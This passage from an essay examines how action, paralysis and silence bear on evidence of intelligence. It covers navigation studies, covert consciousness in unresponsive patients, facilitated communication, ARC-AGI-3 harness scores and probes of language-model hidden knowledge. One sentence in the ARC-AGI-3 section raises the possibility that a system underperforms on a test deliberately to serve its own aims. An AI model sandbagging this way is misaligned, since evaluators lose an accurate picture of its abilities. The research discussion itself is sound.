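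Chrastil and Warren (2013), in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation*, more carefully separated the effects of moving through a space from those of choosing the route. Six groups of adults learned the positions of eight objects in a virtual hedge maze. Two groups walked through it wearing a headset, two were pushed through it in a wheelchair, and two watched a video. In each pair, one group chose the route and the other followed a guide. Then the maze disappeared, and each person had to walk in a straight line from one object to where they remembered another being.

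People who only watched judged directions slightly better than chance. Those in the wheelchair, who could also feel themselves turn and speed up, did no better. The walkers were more accurate. Choosing the route made no difference in any group, so the drivers' advantage on this kind of task may have little to do with deciding where to go.

Walking seems to help because it gives people a measure of distances and turns, which they judge poorly by eye. Chrastil and Warren could not separate the commands to the legs from the feeling of the legs moving, since walking involves both. If the benefit comes from the feeling, a passenger could get it from another good measure of distance. For example, a machine with an odometer might learn an accurate map while someone else drove it.

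Choosing a route does help people learn which places connect. In a companion experiment published in 2015, Chrastil and Warren tested whether people could find their way along the corridors of the maze, often with a familiar path blocked, a task that doesn't require knowing exact distances. Walkers who had chosen their own route did better than walkers who had followed a guide, while walking by itself gave no advantage over watching.

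Children may differ from adults here. In a 1982 study by Nancy Hazen, young children who explored a playhouse by themselves were better at finding shortcuts than children whose parents led them round or carried them. The children who were led did no better than those who were carried. The children who explored by themselves may have done better because they chose where to go, or because choosing made them look more carefully.

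Attention also matters in more recent work on satellite navigation. *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* cites a study in which people learned less about their surroundings when they both made fewer decisions and paid less attention. Acting also helps memory outside navigation. People remember a word better if they have performed an action that goes with it than if they have watched someone else perform it, and according to *Active Navigation in Virtual Environments Benefits Spatial Memory in Older Adults*, this benefit lasts into old age. Other recent work, such as *Investigating the different domains of environmental knowledge acquired from virtual navigation*, describes passive navigation as simply less effective. The hedge-maze experiments suggest that this is too general, because the effect of passive navigation depends on what the traveller has to learn and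 on which part of acting is missing.

Everyone in these studies had also been walking for years. An adult who watches a video of a hedge maze already knows what it looks like to go round a corner. That knowledge may be the only reason they can learn from the video.

### Which skills depend on acting

Passive animals and people had the most trouble with tasks that required them to control their own movements. A kitten stepping off a ledge has to know how its next step will change what it sees and feels, and riding in a gondola gives it almost no examples. Someone reaching for an object seen through a prism has to know how far the hand will miss. Passive subjects did well at learning facts that don't depend on their own movements, such as where a rat will find food or that a tone comes before a shock. V-JEPA 2 fits the same division, since it still needed robot recordings after training on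 a large amount of video.

Even control doesn't always require practice. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk reported in 1960 that newly hatched chicks and day-old goats avoid the deep side of their visual cliff as soon as they can stand. These animals have evolved an ability that kittens have to learn. The carousel experiment therefore shows that kittens aren't born with this skill and usually get it by moving about, but not that acting is its only source. An engineer could presumably build the same knowledge into a machine.

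Every subject in these experiments had some experience of acting. The carried kittens walked in the dark, the carried rats ran about their cages, the dogs had practised on the panel, and the children reached for things and talked. Animals start to move before they are born, and one that never moved a muscle would need a machine to breathe. Raising an animal in complete paralysis to see what it learned would also be cruel.

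Another difficulty is that experimenters tested what the kittens, rats and dogs had learned by letting them act at the end. An animal that had never moved couldn't step off a ledge or press a panel, and its failure wouldn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or only the ability to use it. A test would need some other sign of learning, such as a change in brain activity when an expected tone failed to come.

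Even a positive result from such a test would come from a brain that evolved in ancestors that had to move to survive. These experiments can therefore show that an animal can learn a particular thing without a particular kind of action, but not that a learner could start with no contribution from action at all. Neural networks that learn only from recordings come closer to this because they have neither bodies nor ancestors, but people designed them and appear in most of the recordings.

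## Finding thought in people who cannot respond

Doctors regularly have to decide whether someone who doesn't move still has a working mind. Suppose a doctor asks a woman whose eyes are open after a head injury to squeeze his hand. If she squeezes it every time he asks and not otherwise, she can hear, understand and follow an instruction. If she does nothing, she may be unable to understand him, but she could also be deaf, asleep, paralysed or a speaker of another language.

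A response shows an ability if someone without the ability would be unlikely to respond, but silence shows that the ability is missing only if someone who had it would probably have responded. If someone with the ability responds with probability a, and someone without it responds with probability b, then by Bayes' rule a response multiplies the odds that the person has the ability by a/b, and silence multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

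If the woman can move her hand, a might be 0.9 and b 0.01. A squeeze then multiplies the odds that she understands by 90, and a still hand divides them by about 10. If her hands are paralysed, a and b are both 0, so a still hand leaves the odds unchanged. The doctor is then in the same position as the passing sailor who sees no sign of life from the silent harbour box.

### Awake and paralysed

In 1947 Scott Smith, an anaesthetist at the University of Utah, let his colleagues paralyse him with curare, the drug that Solomon and Turner later gave to their dogs. Surgeons had begun using it to relax patients' muscles, and nobody was sure whether it also dulled the brain. Smith received about two and a half times the dose that stops a person breathing. He could not move at all, and his colleagues kept him alive with artificial ventilation. When the drug wore off, he described what had happened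 around him and said he had been awake and clear-headed throughout.

This counted against a theory that John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism in psychology, had proposed in the 1910s. Watson thought that thinking was mostly talking to oneself, with movements of the larynx and tongue too small for anyone to hear. Edmund Jacobson found some evidence for this in the 1930s, when he recorded faint electrical activity in people's arm muscles as they imagined bending the arm, and in the tongue and lips as they imagined speaking. But curare blocks signals from nerves to muscles, so if thinking consisted of small speech movements, Smith should have stopped thinking when the drug paralysed him.

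Later experiments weaken two possible defences of Watson, that the paralysis may have been incomplete and that following and remembering events isn't the same as thinking. Gandevia, Killian and colleagues totally paralysed three fully conscious people and had them rate their breathlessness on a ten-point scale (*Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, 1993). *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010) quotes a similar study by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, whose volunteers answered questions promptly, corrected the experimenter when he misunderstood an answer, and used a branching questionnaire to say what they needed. To do this, they must have had some muscle that the drug didn't reach, which experimenters can arrange by tightening a cuff around one arm before the injection. Smith had no such way to respond, so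 he could report his thinking only from memory, once he could speak.

As the title of *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* suggests, a paralysed person can't dance but can still think. This counts against comparing intelligence to sailing, at least if sailing requires moving at the time. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that verbal thinking may involve preparing words, because curare acts outside the brain and Smith's brain may have gone on preparing words he couldn't say. Nor does it rule out another weaker claim, Ryle's view that people learn to think silently only after learning to talk, because Smith had already been talking for decades.

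Surgical patients sometimes have Smith's experience by accident. HospiMedica's *Neuromuscular Blockade Masks Anesthetic Awareness* (2014) describes a large British and Irish audit that found about one report of accidental awareness for every 19,600 general anaesthetics. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) reports that paralysing drugs are involved in almost all such cases. An unparalysed patient who woke up would probably move and alert the staff. The audit counted only patients who remembered waking and reported it, so the true rate may be higher.

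Monitors that read the brain's electrical activity can make a paralysed person who is awake appear unconscious. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a 2015 study in which volunteers took paralysing drugs without any anaesthetic. Although they were wide awake, their scores on one monitor fell substantially, and a second type of monitor gave numbers typical of anaesthetised patients. One volunteer believed he was going to die. The likely reason for the low scores is that these monitors also pick up electrical activity from the forehead muscles and count it as a sign of wakefulness. Even a measure taken from the head may therefore depend partly on movement.

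### Imagining tennis

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of being aware of themselves or their surroundings. Doctors call this a vegetative state. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months into an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. As *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* explains, the two tasks increased blood flow in different regions, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

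One objection was that the word "tennis" might set off brain activity automatically, without being understood. Owen's team pointed out that the activity lasted about thirty seconds, until they told her to rest, which is a long time for an automatic reaction to a word. According to a report in The Psychologist at the time, the neurologist Lionel Naccache asked why she never moved on purpose if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. He also warned against generalising from her to other patients, who typically have much more extensive injuries.

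Naccache's question fairly treats silence as evidence, because there is reason to think the ability would have shown itself. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo and colleagues offered a possible answer. In another patient who responded only in the scanner, they found damage to the fibres connecting the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the part of the cortex that commands movement. A patient with this damage could form an intention that never reached the muscles.

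In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity on request. When doctors examined these five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in only three. The researchers then asked one man questions such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for yes and walking around for no. He answered five of six questions correctly and gave no readable answer to the sixth, although nobody could communicate with him at the bedside. Someone guessing would get all five right only one time in 32.

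The man's answers are better evidence of intelligence than imagining tennis on request, because they show that he understood the questions, remembered facts about his life and kept a code in mind. The procedure resembles Putnam's imagined decoding of brain waves, and healthy volunteers can confirm that the decoder works. But it can detect only what the researchers tell a patient to imagine, so a patient who knew his father's name but lost track of the code would look the same as one who knew nothing.

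A brain can also respond to speech without following an instruction. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients whose brains only process language from those who follow instructions. Following instructions is stronger evidence of consciousness, since a sleeping brain can also process some speech.

### How many patients can follow commands

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Some had fMRI scans, some had EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp), and about a third had both. Of the 241 who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in at least one of the brain tests. Doctors had diagnosed 140 of the 241 as being in a coma or vegetative state, and 28 of those 140 responded.

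The same tests also missed most of the patients who could visibly follow commands. Of 112 such patients, only 43 (38%) responded in the scanner or on EEG. The other 69 could understand at least simple instructions, so a negative result is not by itself good evidence that a patient cannot understand them.

We can use the 38% to estimate how many of the unresponsive patients have the ability. Let p be the share who can follow commands, s the test's sensitivity (how often it detects the ability when it is present), and f its false-positive rate (how often it reports the ability when it is absent). The share who test positive is then

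r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

which rearranges to

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Bodien and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate. If it is 5%, then with r = 0.25 and s = 0.38, p is 0.20/0.33, or about 61%. About 146 of the 241 patients would have the ability, and the tests would detect about 55 of them. About 5 of the remaining 95 would test positive by mistake, which gives the observed total of 60 positive results.

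On these assumptions, a positive result raises the chance that a patient can follow commands from 61% to 92%, while a negative result lowers it only to 50%. A family told that "the scan found nothing" has therefore learned very little.

The answer depends on the assumed false-positive rate of 5%. If the rate were zero, p would be 66%, and if it were 10%, p would be 54%. At 25%, false positives could account for all the positive results, even if no patient had the ability. Bodien and colleagues say the centres deliberately used strict statistical methods to avoid false positives. That is reassuring, but false positives have been a problem in the field. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that 3 of 16 vegetative patients had followed commands on EEG, and two years later Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the statistics didn't support the claim.

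The 38% figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages over different tests. The next table repeats the calculation for each combination of tests. It assumes a false-positive rate of about 10% for patients who had both tests, since they had two chances to test positive by mistake.

| Tests | Positive among patients who visibly followed commands | Positive among patients who did not | Implied share of the second group with the ability |
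|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 10 of 32 (31%) | 11 of 61 (18%) | 50% |
| EEG only | 8 of 37 (22%) | 13 of 101 (13%) | 47% |
| Both | 25 of 43 (58%) | 36 of 79 (46%) | 74% |

Weighted by group size, these figures give an overall share of about 57%, close to the first estimate. Dividing the patients by cause of injury works less well. The implied share is 80% among those with injuries from accidents and other blows to the head. Among those whose brains had lacked oxygen, usually because the heart had stopped, 1 of 12 who visibly followed commands tested positive, as did 4 of 45 who did not. The formula then implies that 117% of those 45 can follow commands. This impossible result shows how unreliable a sensitivity estimated from twelve people is.

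Even a precise figure from patients who can respond at the bedside might not apply to those who can't, who may have worse injuries and may tire or lose attention sooner in a scanner. If the tests detect only 30% of those who have the ability, p rises to 80%. But some unresponsive patients may have clear minds and damage mainly to the pathways for movement. In small studies that checked these methods on healthy people, between 70% and 100% responded. If the tests detect 70% of those who have the ability, p falls to 31%.

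The two examinations may also measure different abilities. A patient can squeeze a hand once with a moment's attention, whereas the brain tests require minutes of sustained effort and some short-term memory. Some of the 69 patients whom the tests appeared to miss may therefore lack the more demanding ability. If so, the tests' sensitivity for that ability is higher than 38%, and the share of unresponsive patients who have it is lower than 61%.

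None of these figures applies to unresponsive patients in general. The sample included people who had survived long enough to reach a specialised centre and whose families had the means to get them there. The share of covert responders ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and the centres used different tasks and recruited different patients. The evidence supports the conclusion that many patients who seem unable to follow commands can do so, perhaps most of those in this sample, but it does not establish the 61% figure.

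Timing matters because doctors and families often discuss withdrawing life support within days of an injury. Bodien and colleagues' centres tested 72 unresponsive patients within four weeks of injury, and 12 responded. Some patients may even be moving, but too slightly for anyone to notice. In 2025 Sima Mofakham, Charles Mikell and colleagues at Stony Brook University filmed the faces of comatose patients and used software to track tiny movements of the skin. The software detected eye movements in response to spoken commands about four days earlier, on average, than clinicians did.

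### Whether imagining is acting

All these patients imagined tennis when asked, which someone who answers yes to the evidential question might call acting, but that alone does not make them active agents. A woman who imagines tennis in her hospital bed changes nothing that she will observe, so she is passive. In a scanner her blood flow becomes an output, but she is still passive if the researchers only record it. The man who answered Monti's questions was active if his answers affected what anyone then said to him. As with the forecasts on the box's display, whether a patient is active depends on what other people do with the output.

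Most people who ask whether imagining is an action want to know whether the patient does it on purpose, and the answer seems to be yes. Even Strawson accepted that there are mental activities we can set ourselves to do, and imagining tennis for half a minute on request is a good example. Researchers in this field also see it as an action. Melanie Boly, Owen and others called a 2007 paper on the method "When thoughts become action".

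So the tennis test shows that a person can reveal intelligence without moving, but not that she can do so without doing anything. Lorina Naci, Owen and colleagues came closer to showing that in 2014. They played a short Alfred Hitchcock film to healthy people in a scanner, and activity in brain regions involved in planning and attention rose and fell together across viewers as the plot developed. They then played it to a man who had been unresponsive for sixteen years, and activity in the same regions of his brain followed the same course. To follow the plot, viewers have to remember who has the loaded gun and work out what may happen next.

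Nobody had told the man to imagine anything or to answer a question. If following a film counts as an action, so does nearly everything else a mind does, and the claim that intelligence must act to show itself means little. The film test detects thought only in brains that respond as healthy brains do, so it would miss someone who followed the story with unusual brain activity. Researchers who build probes to read a machine's internal states cannot use a healthy human as a comparison.

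### Messages from the helper

Observers can also credit a person with messages that someone else produced. Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication in Australia in the 1970s for people who could barely speak, and it spread through the United States in the early 1990s. The disabled person, often someone with severe autism, typed while a helper held their hand or arm. Families were astonished that people whom doctors had considered profoundly intellectually disabled seemed to be writing fluent sentences, poems and schoolwork.

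If success shows ability, these messages were overwhelming evidence of intelligence, but it wasn't clear whether the intelligence was the typist's or the helper's. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested twelve typists and their usual helpers by showing each a picture that the other couldn't see. Sometimes the pictures were the same and sometimes different. The typists never correctly named a picture that only they had seen, but several times they typed the name of the picture that only the helper had seen. Other controlled tests gave the same result, and the main professional associations advised against the method.

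This is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Ordinarily, the typist and the helper see and hear the same things, so either could equally well have written a sensible message, just as the ferry's habits fitted either story about the lamp. The experimenter finds out who is writing by changing what one of them knows and checking whether the message changes to match. In terms of Bayes' rule, a and b were nearly equal, because a fluent message was about as likely whether or not the disabled person could write. The message should therefore have left the odds almost unchanged.

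The helpers sincerely believed that they were only steadying the hand, and they moved it without noticing, as people do with the pointer of a Ouija board. The consequences could still be terrible, since some of the typed messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. Janyce Boynton was the helper in one such case. After a test showed that the words came from her, she gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

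These tests show where the messages came from, but not that the disabled people had nothing to say. A typist who couldn't name the picture might have recognised it but had no means of saying so. Rom Houben's case involved both errors. Doctors in Belgium had considered him vegetative for over twenty years, until Steven Laureys and his team concluded from examinations and brain scans that he was conscious. In 2009 newspapers around the world quoted sentences that he had apparently typed with a helper's support. Laureys then showed him objects and words while the helper was out of the room, and afterwards the pair couldn't type any of them correctly. The sentences weren't Houben's, but this result didn't undermine the examinations and scans that had overturned the old diagnosis.

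### Cortex cut off from the world

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects most or all of one half of the cortex from the rest of the brain but leaves the tissue in place with its blood supply. The isolated tissue receives nothing from the eyes, ears or skin, although in some patients it still gets signals from the nose, and it can't control any muscles. The child relies on the other half and can't report anything that happens in the isolated part, so nobody can find out whether it thinks by asking the child.

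Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed EEG recordings from ten children, made while they were awake, before the operation and between seven months and three years after it. They looked for slow waves, which rise and fall less than about twice a second and dominate deep sleep. They also measured the *spectral exponent*, which describes how quickly the power of the signal, P, falls as the frequency f increases:

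P(f) ∝ f^x

With an exponent x of −1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and with −2 it cuts the power to a quarter. A more negative exponent therefore means slow activity makes up more of the signal. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Unlike the operating-theatre monitors that gave misleading readings in paralysed people, this measure has also been checked on locked-in patients, who are conscious but can barely move.

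After the operation, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. It matched the exponent recorded from 44 healthy children in the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected half of each child's brain still looked awake. But unlike in normal sleep, the isolated cortex produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to generate, and its slow waves were weaker and longer. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

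Brain scans are less conclusive. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children. A computer classifier rated the isolated half of the brain as similar to the brains of minimally conscious patients, who show some signs of awareness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, examined eight isolated hemispheres in which the relevant regions of the default-mode network had survived. This network is more active when people daydream, remember or plan. Activity in its regions still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people, but the usual opposition between this network and other regions was weaker.

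Bauer and colleagues describe the network's activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is strong evidence for or against consciousness, since the network can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, and psychedelic drugs can disrupt it in people who are having vivid experiences. The EEG result is probably better evidence, because slow waves reflect moments when cortical cells fall silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires.

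Even so, slow waves don't prove that experience is absent. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have prominent slow waves while fully conscious. People woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience 22% to 50% of the time, depending on the study, and otherwise described a dream or a vague sense of having dreamed. In the deepest stage, the share reporting no experience is higher, at about 70%. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region that is behaving differently from its surroundings. Both teams suggest a more direct test, stimulating the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is.

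These children aren't good evidence that a brain needs to interact with the world in order to think, because the operation cuts two kinds of connection at once. The isolated cortex loses its senses and its control of the body, and it also loses the signals from the brainstem and thalamus that keep a normal brain awake. Colombo and colleagues think the loss of these signals is the main cause of the slow waves, since the other hemisphere also lost its partner but kept the signals and stayed awake. Smith couldn't act either, but his arousal systems were working. Nobody has yet recorded from a human cortex that still receives these arousal signals but has lost all its other connections.

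The result also bears more on awareness than on knowledge. This cortex developed inside a child who saw, touched and moved, and some of what it learned may survive in the connections between its cells, just as a French speaker still knows French while asleep. But we can't wake the cortex to check, as we could with her. Where the isolated cortex still receives signals from the nose, Colombo and colleagues propose testing whether it responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. If it does, it has kept some memory of the world and can still compare new information with it. If it doesn't, the memory may be gone, or it may remain in tissue that never wakes up enough to use it.

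## What tests and inner measurements reveal about a machine

Unlike a doctor studying a patient, researchers studying a machine can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, change one thing about its situation, and record every number inside it. This should make it easier to distinguish what the machine can do from what it happens to do. But their findings still depend on how they connect the machine to the test and how they examine its internals.

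### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. A language model plays through a *harness*, which is software that sends it the state of the game, passes back its moves and determines what it can remember between turns. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

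With the "Standard" harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse previous work. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap appears at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
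| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. TNW also corrects its own published comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

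The adapter mainly gives Astra back its own earlier work, which is like letting a person remember the previous turn. It does little of the thinking, unlike the helpers in facilitated communication, who were writing the messages themselves. This makes it a fair interface by the test suggested earlier for adding a display to the silent box. A third harness is harder to judge because it let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra built one program to find routes and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

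ARC Prize will continue to report both main scores, because the Standard harness compares different companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer designed for it. The higher score is better evidence of Astra's capability. A system that can play the games might score 17.5% because it keeps losing its earlier reasoning, but a system that can't play them is very unlikely to score 99.9%. A low score is evidence against an ability only if a system with that ability would probably have scored higher. A system may also underperform deliberately if a low score would serve one of its aims.

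ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the adapter Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as calling this "effectively reaching human parity". The comparison is probably fairer with the adapter than without it, since people also remember their recent thoughts.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a difference in performance between people and machines doesn't show a difference in competence unless both worked under comparable constraints. For example, image-recognition programs confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects. This doesn't necessarily show that they see nothing the way people do, because they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose from a list too, people picked the machine's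 label more often than chance would predict.

### Static and interactive puzzles

The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, consists of static puzzles. Each shows a few coloured grids and what a hidden rule turns them into, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Answering doesn't change the puzzle, so a passive agent with a display could take this test, as it could the C-Test. It couldn't take ARC-AGI-3, because a player who never presses anything learns almost nothing about the controls. ARC Prize says it made the newer test partly because agents in the real world usually have to get information by interacting with their surroundings.

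ARC Prize lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning. A long game also takes memory. A static puzzle mainly tests modelling, and everything the solver needs stays on the page. So if a model solves most of the static puzzles but few of the games, it may be weak at exploring, setting goals, planning or remembering, or the harness may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

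The two harnesses help to answer this for Astra. Both let it explore the same games, and changing what it could carry forward removed nearly the whole shortfall. Astra could explore well but had trouble keeping what it had worked out. The 17.5% result alone might have led someone to conclude that it couldn't learn by exploring.

A system that cannot act needs a different test. Researchers could record a person playing an unfamiliar game, stop the recording at various points, and ask the system to predict the next screen. The recording would include the player's actions, so the system could learn from it what the controls do. If the system predicted well, this would show that it can model the game, which ARC-AGI-3 could not have revealed. If it predicted badly after watching plenty of informative play, the lack of opportunity to act would not fully explain its failure.

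Astra's notes look like evidence of a world model. As it played, Astra developed a shorthand for recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. But notes are also outputs, and another system might play equally well without writing any. Two groups of theorems give a more general reason to infer a world model from success.

### When competence requires a world model

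In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if a system continues to decide well after a wide enough range of known changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment. They studied tasks such as forecasting, in which a decision doesn't affect the thing it is about, so the result covers predictors.

The example of the lamp and the ferry shows how decisions can reveal such a model. Switching the lamp on keeps the ferry in port with probability 0.9 if the captain obeys the lamp, but 0.5 if he and the lamp-keeper both follow gale warnings. Suppose we tell a predictor that a tug will tow the ferry out with probability q, and that otherwise someone will switch the lamp on and let the captain decide. We then ask the predictor to bet on whether the ferry will stay.

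In the first story, the ferry stays with probability 0.9 × (1 − q), so a good predictor bets on "stay" until q reaches 4/9 and on "sail" after that. In the second story, it should bet on "sail" as soon as q is above zero. The value of q at which its bet changes shows which story it has learned and how strong an effect it attributes to the lamp. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such mixtures of changes to recover the whole causal structure. If the predictor's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

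This condition is demanding because the system has to cope with changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones it can't observe. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, and the proof excludes some finely balanced environments in which a cause never changes the expected result. Few real predictors have faced anything like this range of changes, though Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal structure.

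Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which it can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can see which choices the agent would make can then estimate P, with an error of at most

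√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose that a lock gate sticks on 30% of attempts. We give an agent a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a left-hand button and then having the gate stick at most k times in 20 attempts, or by pressing a right-hand button and then having it stick more than k times. A perfect agent presses the right-hand button for every k up to 5 and the left-hand button from 6 onwards, because 6 is the smallest k for which the gate is more likely than not to stick at most k times. Dividing 6 by 20 gives 0.3, the probability that the gate sticks, and we can work this out by observing only which button the agent presses first for each k.

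The formula shows why longer goals require better models. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can be optimal without a world model.

The original assumptions are stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues tested an agent in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, yet they still recovered an accurate model on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) then proved a version that requires good performance only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at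 random and can't see the whole environment.

In Cifuentes's extension, the goals concern the true state of the environment, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need a world model. An agent that always sees the same grey screen can do as well as possible while knowing nothing about what is behind it. Nayebi similarly points out that competence requires an agent to distinguish only the situations that its goals test. He also shows that even perfect knowledge of what each action tends to cause doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions, as in the example of the captain who sometimes does the opposite of what the lamp indicates.

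The theorems also show less about a machine's insides than the phrase "contain world models" suggests. The proofs use only the agent's choices. An enormous look-up table like Block's would therefore contain a world model in this sense, because someone could calculate the probabilities from its entries. Limited memory, rather than the theorem, rules out such a table in a real machine. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. The proof also doesn't show that the agent has separate parts that affect one another in the right way, as Chalmers required in his reply to the claim that a rock computes everything.

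The converse doesn't follow either. Richens and Everitt prove that a good enough causal model is sufficient for working out good decisions, but a system might have the model and never work them out. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have a world model and still fail because it plans badly, and their method might then miss the model. The silent harbour box is an extreme case. It never responds to any goal or change, so no one can learn anything about P from its behaviour, even if an engineer could find an accurate estimate of P in its circuits.

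### Hidden knowledge

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue that we should judge intelligence only by *black-box* testing, in which the tester sees just the inputs and outputs. They reserve *white-box* testing, in which the tester also sees the system's internal workings, for finding out why a system failed. But their definition of intelligence combines learning, knowledge and reasoning, and they count a false prediction that follows logically from false information as a failure of knowledge, not reasoning. A single wrong answer can look the same whether knowledge or reasoning failed, and a system that gives no answers leaves the tester no errors to classify. Their definition therefore gives a tester a reason to look inside the system.

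A common way to look inside a language model is with a *probe*. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. To build a probe that detects correct answers, researchers feed the model many questions paired with right and wrong answers and record a hidden state h for each pair. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Finally, they test the probe on questions that they didn't use to choose the weights.

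*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used such a probe to investigate whether language models know more than they express. It measures knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This share, K, depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, while internal methods can also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

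One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model Gemma gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
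| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually have answered "BMW", but the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies greatly between models.

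Gekhman and colleagues also had each model answer every question 1,000 times. For 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list, and in 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

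The probe's correct training examples were the model's first-choice answers, and the wrong ones came from more random sampling, so the probe could have learned to treat likely answers as correct. That can't explain the result, because it would have led the probe to rank an answer the model never produced low. A stronger objection is that the added answers came from a database of real facts, while some of the wrong ones may have been invented. The probe might then rank a real author above made-up names without any information about who wrote the book. The result would be more convincing if the probe also ranked the right author above other real authors whom the model had never named.

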